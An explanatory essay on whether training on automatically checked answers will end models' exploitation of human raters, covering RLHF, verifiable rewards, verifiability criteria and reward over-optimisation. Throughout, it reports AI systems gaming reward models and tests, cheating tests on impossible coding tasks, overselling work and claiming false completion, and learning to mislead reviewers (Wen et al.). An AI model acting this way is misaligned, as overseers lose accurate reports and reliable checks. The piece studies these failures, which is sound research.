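# Whether the highest-stakes future AI work will depend on unverifiable human judgment

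## Training on checked answers and training on human approval

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers turn that general ability into useful behaviour. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for instance by running code to see whether it works. For others the reward depends on what a person thinks of the output.

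A model trained on people's opinions of its answers can learn to give answers that people like but that don't help them. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can grade, mainly mathematics and code, and some observers conclude that models will eventually stop fooling their raters. Others reply that no program can grade strategy, policy advice, the choice of research directions, or research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). They think the highest-stakes work will still depend on the judgment of people whom a model can mislead.

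Suppose a software company gives a model two jobs. The first is to fix a bug in the company's payment system, and the repaired code must pass a suite of tests. The second is to write a memo on whether to ship the fix today or hold it until after a busy sales weekend, and a release manager judges the memo.

### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established method for outputs like the memo. The model writes two or more memos for the same request, and a person reads a pair and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives a single memo a numerical score. Training usually fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring memo A to memo B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, rising to about 73% if A leads by one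 point. The language model then writes new memos, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds that score well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

Developers use a reward model because training requires scores for far more memos than managers could read. The model is trained only on which memos readers preferred when they read them. No step measures whether shipping that day was a good idea. Human approval here means a training score or an acceptance decision that rests on a person's opinion of the output, either directly or through a model that imitates such opinions.

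### Learning from checked answers

An automatic check is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable without a person or a model judging it. Examples include test suites, which can check the bug fix, and proof checkers, which go through a formal mathematical proof line by line. A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from an automatic check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

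A popular algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation, grades attempts at the same task against one another. Say the model writes four patches for the bug and only one passes the tests, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each patch then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25. The passing patch lies 0.75 above it and each failing patch 0.25 below. The squared distances are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing patch therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing patch has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update makes the passing patch's tokens more likely and the others' less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

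If three patches had passed, each pass would have scored +0.58 and the one failure −1.73. The rarer result always gets the larger weight. If all four patches pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so developers need tasks that the model solves some of the time. In practice the groups are larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. DeepSeek also limited how much a single update could change the model and penalised it for drifting from a reference copy.

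The same arithmetic works on scores from a reward model, and DeepSeek used it on both kinds of score. The two methods differ in where the score comes from.

### Rater exploitation and the turn to verifiable rewards

Rater exploitation occurs when a model learns to get higher ratings for its output without improving the output's quality. If release managers tend to prefer memos that sound certain and agree with their existing plans, the reward model learns both preferences because they help predict which memos the managers will choose. Training then favours memos that sound confident and agree with the managers' plans, regardless of the state of the code. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive.

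Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave an influential early statement of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguished goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading him of something, from goals that are hard to measure, such as helping him figure out what is true. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can succeed by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice's election would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure which advice succeeded. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goals by searching through huge numbers of strategies for achieving whatever people can measure. People would notice failures for a while and improve their proxies, the measurable things that stand in for what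 they care about. Eventually, he argued, these repairs would become too complex for human reasoning.

Verifiable rewards became prominent with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released its o1 series in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed method for training one. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, purely on rule-based rewards. A program compared final answers with known solutions or ran code against test cases, and a minor rule enforced the format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, a weakness Christiano had described in general terms, and because retraining them took a lot of computing.

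Automatic grading also appealed to developers because it allowed training at a larger scale. When people grade the work, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders to check, and graders for hard tasks are scarce and expensive. Automatic grading removes that limit, so computing power becomes the main constraint, as the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*.

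### The argument that the worry is dissolving

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Training is moving from human approval to automatic checks.
2. Automatic checks cannot be fooled as people can.
3. The most important work can itself be checked automatically, or models will learn to do it well from work that can.

Together, the premises imply that rater exploitation is temporary, limited to the period when developers had nothing better than opinions to train on. The conclusion requires every premise. If training moved to checks and the checks were perfect, but premise 3 failed, the company would have reliable bug fixes but no more reason than before to trust the memo.

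Premise 2 depends on a difference between test suites and human raters. Human raters can favor confident prose or answers that confirm their own plans, while a test suite has no such preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, adds that a program returns the same score every time and that developers can work out in advance what a known computation will encourage. A learned reward model is only an approximation, and training can exploit its errors.

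The two routes in premise 3 correspond to Toner's two questions, which are where else developers can grade hard problems automatically and how much skill in graded areas will spill over into others. The company might, for example, record which shipped fixes caused outages and train on those records. Or it might rely on generalisation, in which ability or behaviour learned on one kind of task carries over to another, and hope that a model with long practice at finding real bugs also reasons carefully about release dates. Toner saw some early signs of spillover. Reasoning models often go back when they notice a mistake, or break a problem into parts, and those habits are useful well outside mathematics. In 2025 she guessed that automatic grading would cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that generalisation would then let developers train models for much of the rest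 with small, hand-picked sets of examples.

### The opposing claim

The memo shows why others are unconvinced. If the company ships and the payment system holds up over the weekend, the advice may have been sound or merely lucky, and nobody can see what would have happened if the company had waited. A score based on the outcome would arrive late and would reflect chance as well as the quality of the reasoning. So the manager grades the memo by reading it. A minister receiving advice on a treaty and a laboratory director choosing between research programmes are in the same position, but their decisions are less frequent and do more harm when they go wrong.

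On this view, training on checked answers could even make the problem worse. A model that gets better at mathematics and code can also construct better arguments, while its readers get no better at judging them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this claim some support, concluding that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing and that learned rewards become easier to exploit as training continues.

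The critics also dispute premise 2. Christiano's examples of measures that diverge from their purpose include reported crime and corporate profit, which are counts rather than opinions. A test suite is also a measure, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on training a scientific model, lists manipulating the tests among the hazards of training in environments that run code. Giving a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) a rubric, or written list of criteria, does not settle premise 3 either. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such scores "remain proxy objectives".

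The opposing claim also needs evidence that the important work is hard to check, even in parts, and that people misjudge it in a consistent direction. If managers' errors were random, they would largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons and leave a model little to exploit, but a shared bias toward confident prose would remain.

### Whether training is moving to automatic checks

Premise 1 is the easiest to test, because several developers describe their methods. For reasoning, developers have shifted to verifiable rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls them the "post-training method of choice", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes them as the dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Some developers use only verifiable rewards in their reinforcement learning.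 The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing so because every task in the data had an unambiguous programmatic check and a reward model would only have added noise.

General-purpose models have relied partly on human approval from the start. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built the released R1 with a final round of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked teaching the model to exploit them. During the round, R1's score on the mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek did not isolate the effect of the preference rewards, and a benchmark of this type cannot separate a better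 reply from a more pleasing one. Still, the result helps explain why a company selling a general assistant would keep some form of approval in its training.

Developers were still doing so in 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained three specialist versions of its reasoning model: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Human preference signals remained part of the training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a document released with the model) reports that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" to help improve its models.

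DeepSeek's next generation moved further from RLHF. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company scores easily verified tasks with simple rules or test cases. For hard-to-verify tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which relied on a large set of human comparisons, with rubrics and a judge model. The judge is the same network that produces the answers, and DeepSeek trains it to answer and grade jointly, using only a small, varied set of human annotations.

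DeepSeek is using less human labour in post-training, even for work like the memo. But a judge model applying a rubric is not an automatic check, since its score is still a judgment about whether the memo is good. DeepSeek had already moved in this direction with R1, whose helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 comparisons from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than from people. Premise 1 therefore holds for mathematics, code and tasks with a testable result. For the memo, training has moved from human judgments towards model judgments, which is not enough to support the optimistic argument.

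## What makes a task automatically checkable

An automatic check depends on a specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy. For the payment bug, the specification might require every order total to equal the item prices plus tax, to the penny. In *Good Benchmarks*, Ivan Bercovich (2026) calls a task verifiable if a program is all but guaranteed to detect errors and to accept correct solutions. He draws on work on Terminal Bench, a collection of difficult command-line tasks for AI agents.

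A check can reject most wrong answers and still pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches for a bug and 40 of them are correct. If the tests accept all 40 and only 5% of the 960 wrong ones, 48 of the 88 patches that pass are wrong. Training on these results would reward more bad patches than good ones.

Bercovich also wants tasks to be well specified. As a rough guide, he imagines two experts who each read the task description and write their own checking program. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one program will pass the other. Two engineers could probably write programs that agree on the order totals, but two release managers would struggle to do the same for the memo, since one might count outages and the other lost sales.

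Even with a clear specification, writing the check takes care. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires every check to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a known finished state. For the payment bug, the tests must therefore fail on the broken code and pass on a repair that an engineer has confirmed. A program that looked for the engineer's exact lines of code would satisfy that rule but reject every other correct repair. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage, which examines whether the check captures the instruction or only matches the reference solution. Bercovich reports that this fault is common. People who write checks work backwards from their own solution and end up testing for a software library that the task never mentioned.

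Many useful checks can only rule answers out. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes checks where a failure is evidence that the answer is wrong, while a pass means only that the program found none of the errors it looked for. Unit tests, which run code on particular inputs, work this way. So does a rule that a timetable may not put one teacher in two rooms at once. A program could apply a few such rules to the release memo, such as rejecting any memo that doesn't name a date, but passing them would be almost no evidence that the advice is good.

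### Wei's five conditions

A perfectly accurate check is little use for training if it takes a year to run. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make it easier to train a model on a task:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. **Speed:** verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale:** a developer can verify many solutions at the same time.
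4. **Low noise:** the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

Wei uses the list to predict which tasks AI will master, but it also describes what makes a task checkable. Each property is a matter of degree, and a task can have some without the others. A sudoku has the first four but lacks the fifth, because a completed grid is either right or wrong. Wei considers this a minor drawback, since developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems. His example of a task that is slow to check is proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli. The diet takes a moment to propose, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

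How easily a task can be checked depends on the task itself and on how much work people have already done to prepare for checking it. Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Checking unfamiliar code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written tests with good coverage, a program can check any number of solutions quickly. Wei notes that preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a checker would still have to look up anyone not on the list.

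The word "noise" in the fourth condition is easy to misread, because a program that returns the same score every time has no random noise, yet its scores can still depart from quality in a consistent direction. According to *What Broke & Why*, the gap between score and goal is small for matching final answers in mathematics and locating objects in images, but large for search behaviour and badly designed web tasks, even though programs can score those too. A developer therefore has to establish separately that the score measures the right thing.

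Wei also counts quick checks by people as verification. He says any layperson could quickly tell whether a website like Instagram was working properly. Under the definitions used here, that is human approval, and the layperson would probably miss a security hole. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asks for an automated process that rewards each attempt. He adds that the environment must allow many attempts and be resettable, so that the model can start again. Wei's list doesn't include resetting, but that requirement sharply separates the company's two jobs, because an engineer can restore the broken payment code as often as training requires, while the company can't rerun a sales weekend.

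### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A task can be hard to check because it fails any one of these conditions, so hard-to-check tasks may have little else in common. Checking the diet takes time and money, while checking the memo requires agreement about what the company wants, which a bigger budget would not produce. A forecast that puts both in one category will probably be wrong about at least one of them.

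The alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a different division in 2024, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts this division and describes a spectrum. Tasks at the crisp end, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria and verifiable success, and experts reliably agree about them. For tasks at the fuzzy end, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

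This definition of crispness combines two properties, a clear criterion and the ability to apply it quickly, and a task can have one without the other. Doctors could agree in advance to judge the bison diet by, say, deaths and heart attacks over ten years. The criterion would be clear, but nobody could apply it this week. Crisp work can also contain fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for ways to make another misbehave. The search looks like a well-defined job, but the system still has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

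Fuzzy tasks differ in how well people judge them. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down rules for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues class both this task and writing as easy to supervise, and argue that models write well because people can give a reliable training signal. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that reliable rewards for writing are hard to construct, because DeepSeek was discussing rewards that a training system can compute and optimise against for a long time. People may judge an essay well, but a model trained to imitate their judgments can still be exploited.

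The Institute calls the remaining difficult tasks *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. These lack clear evaluation criteria, and people systematically misjudge them. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The case shows that experts can share an error for decades. But people can later find a decisive test for a question they judged badly, so poor human judgment today does not make a task permanently uncheckable.

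Shared errors of this kind make rater exploitation possible. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in alignment research, the mistakes that survive training on human ratings will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Why a check can be missing

At least six obstacles can stand between a task and an automatic check.

The simplest obstacle is the **effort** that checking takes. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. UI-Mate automated the writing of its checks because writing them by hand was expensive, since the instruction, the starting conditions and the reward all have to agree. This obstacle is also the most likely to shrink, because money and better tools can both reduce it.

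**Delay** is harder to reduce by adding resources. More researchers could run a larger diet trial, but they would still have to wait ten years to see the effects of ten years on the diet.

**Disagreement about the criterion** for success can persist even when all the results are known. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science developed to handle. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no objective definition of equity. Its members may therefore accept the same figures on a tax reform and still disagree about whether it worked. They concluded that such policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", but many statements within a policy proposal can be, such as a forecast that a tax will raise a certain sum.

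When there is an **unseen alternative**, as with the release memo, the observer sees one outcome and has nothing to compare it with. Medical researchers solve this by giving the treatment to one group and withholding it from another, but most strategic decisions have no second group.

When a **decision happens once**, people can't use trial and error. A summary of Rittel and Webber's ten characteristics in *Wicked Problems* includes the claim that every solution is a "one-shot operation". Danger can also rule out trial and error, because people may have good reason not to run a test even if they can. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A doctor can learn a great deal by giving a new drug to a patient, but the patient may die. A petri-dish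 experiment is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Griffin contrasts this with training a model to make money, where a developer can start with a virtual trading account and move to a real one, accepting a little more risk for more direct feedback.

Finally, **the AI may be trying to look good**. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own experience that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks, especially ones that a program cannot easily check. But automatic checks do not remove the problem. According to Anthropic figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when its coding task was impossible.

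The table shows how these obstacles apply to five tasks. The bug fix is the payment repair, the diet is Wei's, and the policy memo advises a government on a major national reform.

| Obstacle | Sudoku | Bug fix | New diet | Research direction | National policy memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Trivial | Low once tests exist | High: a large trial | High: someone must do the research | Very high: a government must enact the policy |
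| Delay | None | Minutes for tests, longer for rare faults | Years | Often years | Years, often after the next election |
| Disagreement about the criterion | None | Little, with a full specification | Some, over which health outcomes matter most | Considerable | Deep, because values differ |
| Unseen alternative | No alternative needed | Engineers can run old and new code side by side | A control group supplies it | Usually unseen, unless another team tries it | Mostly unseen, though regions may differ |
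| One-time decision | No | No | No: many people can try it | Partly: careers and budgets limit retries | Usually |
| Author trying to look good | No effect on a complete check | Can exploit gaps in the tests | Can oversell the idea, but has less influence on a well-run trial | Can mislead reviewers | Can mislead ministers and advisers |

The sudoku has none of these obstacles. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) adds that the effort of solving such puzzles can grow exponentially with their size, while the effort of checking a solution grows far more slowly. The diet and the policy memo both take years to test, but researchers can recruit thousands of people, give only half of them the diet and repeat the trial if they doubt the result. A government can sometimes pilot a reform in one region, but it cannot observe the whole country over the same period both with and without the reform.

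Tasks as broad as these also contain many separate claims, and the work needed to check them varies by claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) shows this with logic puzzles. To reject the statement that the Dane owns the dog, a solver must find a set of clues that cannot all hold if the statement is true. The paper measures the difficulty of checking by the size of the smallest such set, which may be one clue for one statement and several for another about the same puzzle. In the release memo, the company's records can settle whether the last outage took four hours, but not whether the risk of another is worth taking.

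Reviewers who concentrate on checkable claims can get a distorted picture of the whole. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's consultation with a patient. A sceptical panel reviewed a list of suspected errors and confirmed 37 of the 115 in doses or measured values (32.2%) and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. For three categories that required a judgment about what the note ought to contain or convey, the rate was a fifth to a seventh of the rate for doses. The paper attributes part of this difference to the standard of review, which favoured errors that a sceptic could settle by looking at the text, so the low rate does not mean that the notes were sound in those respects.

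### Not yet, not in time, and not at all

Some tasks look uncheckable only because nobody has built the check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave the same research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have seemed unverifiable. A program could measure the attempts from later models. A list of uncheckable tasks made one year may therefore be out of date the next.

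Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a mathematical way to separate missing information from a missing answer. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the request removes. The best reliability any model can reach is then

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and the shortfall, 1 − R*, divides into a part that further information could remove and a part that no information could. Suppose the company has eight equally likely release plans, which is three bits of uncertainty. The request rules out four of them, removing one bit. Past outage records would rule out two more, removing another. The choice between the last two is a matter of taste. The ceiling is one third with the request alone and two thirds with the records, and the last third is out of reach.

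Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when the request contains everything needed to check the answer, as in arithmetic or code with a complete specification. A task is "ideally verifiable" if the request lacks information that would make the answer checkable, as in medical diagnosis. Creative writing and open-ended advice count as unverifiable because their correctness depends partly on subjective factors. The boundary between the last two categories is not firm, since Majumdar treats a user's style preferences as information that someone could supply. A minister could likewise state how much growth to give up for a fairer distribution, which would make policy advice more checkable against those aims. The definitions also leave out time and cost, so a diagnosis counts as ideally verifiable even if the only decisive test is an autopsy.

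For the dispute about AI, when a check can be done matters more than whether it is possible in principle. A check used to decide whether to accept a particular memo must be finished before the manager acts, but one used for training can come later, provided that similar decisions keep recurring. If the company makes 500 release decisions a year, a developer can train the next model on how they turned out, although the records will show only what followed from the option each manager chose. The manager reading Friday's memo would still have no check on that memo, but could judge the model by its track record. A government facing a once-in-a-generation reform has neither a check on the advice it receives nor a track record on similar decisions.

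Some work may never produce an outcome to check it against, such as an argument that leads to no testable prediction. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which he thinks people have a good record of evaluating, from conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He considers that method comparatively weak.

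The critics' claim holds even if important work can eventually be checked, provided the checks arrive too late both for the decision at hand and for training the models that people will rely on. The critics must still show that people judge such work badly, since people judge the photograph of the bus well. The optimists need the checks to exist before developers hand the work over, or they need skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer to it.

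## Whether checking is easier than doing the work

People often judge work they could not have produced. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a release manager who can't program can see that the payment page won't load. If judging is generally this much easier than doing, human approval could be good enough for tasks that automatic checks don't cover, even if the judges are far less capable than the AI.

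### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Theoretical computer science has an exact version of this intuition. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check within such a time. Suppose an accountant at the software company wants to know whether some of six refunds (£14, £23, £31, £38, £46 and £57) add up to a £100 gap in the books. There are 64 selections, and she may have to try most of them. But if a colleague suggests £23, £31 and £46, she can check the suggestion with two additions. With 40 refunds there are about 1.1 trillion selections, but checking one takes at most 39 additions.

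Every problem in P is also in NP, but the reverse is widely believed, though not proven, to be false. If this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is true, then for some problems a program can check answers quickly but can't find them quickly. There are better ways to search the refunds than trying every selection, but if the conjecture is true, none of them is fast on all large cases.

This advantage applies only when the colleague finds a selection that adds up to £100. If the colleague reports that there is none, no known method gives a short proof of that in every case, so the accountant may have to repeat the search. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a patch has a security hole by breaking in, but to prove that it has none, the engineer must rule out every possible attack.

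### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people have drawn the wrong lesson from P and NP. NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that solutions are usually easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one that prints one word and stops. Checking whether a given program halts is much harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it correctly for every case.

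One commenter replied that a judge doesn't have to rule on every case. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, someone who receives a baffling program can ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter suggested accepting only programs without loops or recursive calls. This rule never accepts a program that runs forever, though it rejects many that halt. Others objected that Wentworth had left out the proof. For problems in NP, whoever gives the answer also supplies evidence for it, and a judge can refuse any answer whose evidence is too hard to follow.

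The discussion then turned to authors who want to fool the judge. Such an author will send a program that looks as if it obviously halts, rather than a baffling one, and hide the flaw where the judge is unlikely to look. The first commenter accepted that this is harder, but pointed out that a second AI could search for the flaw, so the person would only have to decide whether the reported flaw is real. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. A sceptic answered that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that remain hard to recognise even after someone points them out, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. Someone who reports a security hole in software can show that it is real by attacking the system,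 but nobody can test a reported flaw in the release memo's reasoning this way.

Wentworth's example shows that checking is not always easier than doing. It is weaker evidence about delegated work, because a customer can usually reject an answer they can't follow and ask for another. But asking again only helps if clear, good answers exist, and if the author's answers become clearer because they have improved. Reinforcement learning from human approval makes the second condition less likely to hold, because it sends work back thousands of times until the ratings rise, and a model can raise them by exploiting the raters as well as by improving the work.

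### Choosing the best-rated of many outputs

A simple calculation shows how much a judge's mistakes matter under this kind of selection. Suppose the AI model writes 1,000 memos and the company keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the memo's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

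| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Expected rating of the chosen memo | Expected quality of the chosen memo | Number of memos from which a perfect judge would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | About 55 |
| 2 | 7.24 | 1.45 | 8 or 9 |

In the last row, the ratings have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.236, so the top rating is about 3.24 × 2.236 = 7.24. The expected quality for a given rating is that rating multiplied by quality's share of the variance. Here that share is one fifth, so the expected quality for the top rating is 1.45. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and interpret it to mean that choosing the highest rating selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the rating, in proportion to their variances.

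The chosen memo's quality is far below its rating, but the memo is still better than about 93% of those the model wrote. Choosing from a million memos instead of 1,000 would raise the expected quality from 1.45 to 2.17 and the rating from 7.24 to 10.87. Under these assumptions, choosing from more memos always raises the expected quality, but it also widens the gap between rating and quality.

### When the errors have heavy tails

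That reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as is typical of financial returns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a judge accepts only outputs rated above some threshold and keeps raising it. They prove that if error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of the accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

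Suppose a judge's rating of a memo is the memo's quality plus an error, where quality follows a standard normal distribution and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A memo could get a rating of 10 from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, but a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million memos, and an error above 5 occurs once in 125. An average memo would need an error of 10, and errors that large occur once in 1,000. Almost every memo with such a high rating is therefore an ordinary memo that the judge has greatly overrated.

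Developers often try to limit the effect of a reward model's errors by penalising the language model for drifting from its original version, as DeepSeek did. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not work when the errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an output that the reward model vastly overrates. These rare outputs can make its average reward arbitrarily high without improving its quality.

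Whether real judges make errors of this kind has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They didn't measure human judges, and they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Without that independence, light tails don't ensure that a high threshold selects good outputs. In one of their counterexamples, a judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, but its scores for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean are erratic, though right on average. If the threshold is high enough, nearly everything the judge accepts comes from this middle group, because only those outputs can be greatly overrated.

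### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising answers against an imperfect judge. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then used these to choose answers or to train a model to produce them. As they optimised harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

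When the imitation picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from what the original model would write. The constants α and β depend on the imitation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the selected answers are no better than unselected ones at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

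Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall in quality, since quality would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. The language model's size made little difference, but the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. Because the simulated human was right by definition, the experiment measured only errors in imitating a judge. Mistakes by real judges would add to those errors.

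More human labels help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the average gain in quality in a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Limited optimisation or limited data can restrict the gain. If we ignore p and the constants, increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the data ceiling by only 41%. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest imitation, log M itself fitted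 almost as well. The proof covers labels that are correct or randomly wrong, and does not account for the damage from a bias all the judges share.

### Training on approval with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model appeared to learn to mislead human reviewers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. One was to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program for a competition-style problem. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

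For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgments to train one for programming, so they used an automatic check instead. They noticed that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, and they made the check equally superficial by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

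| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

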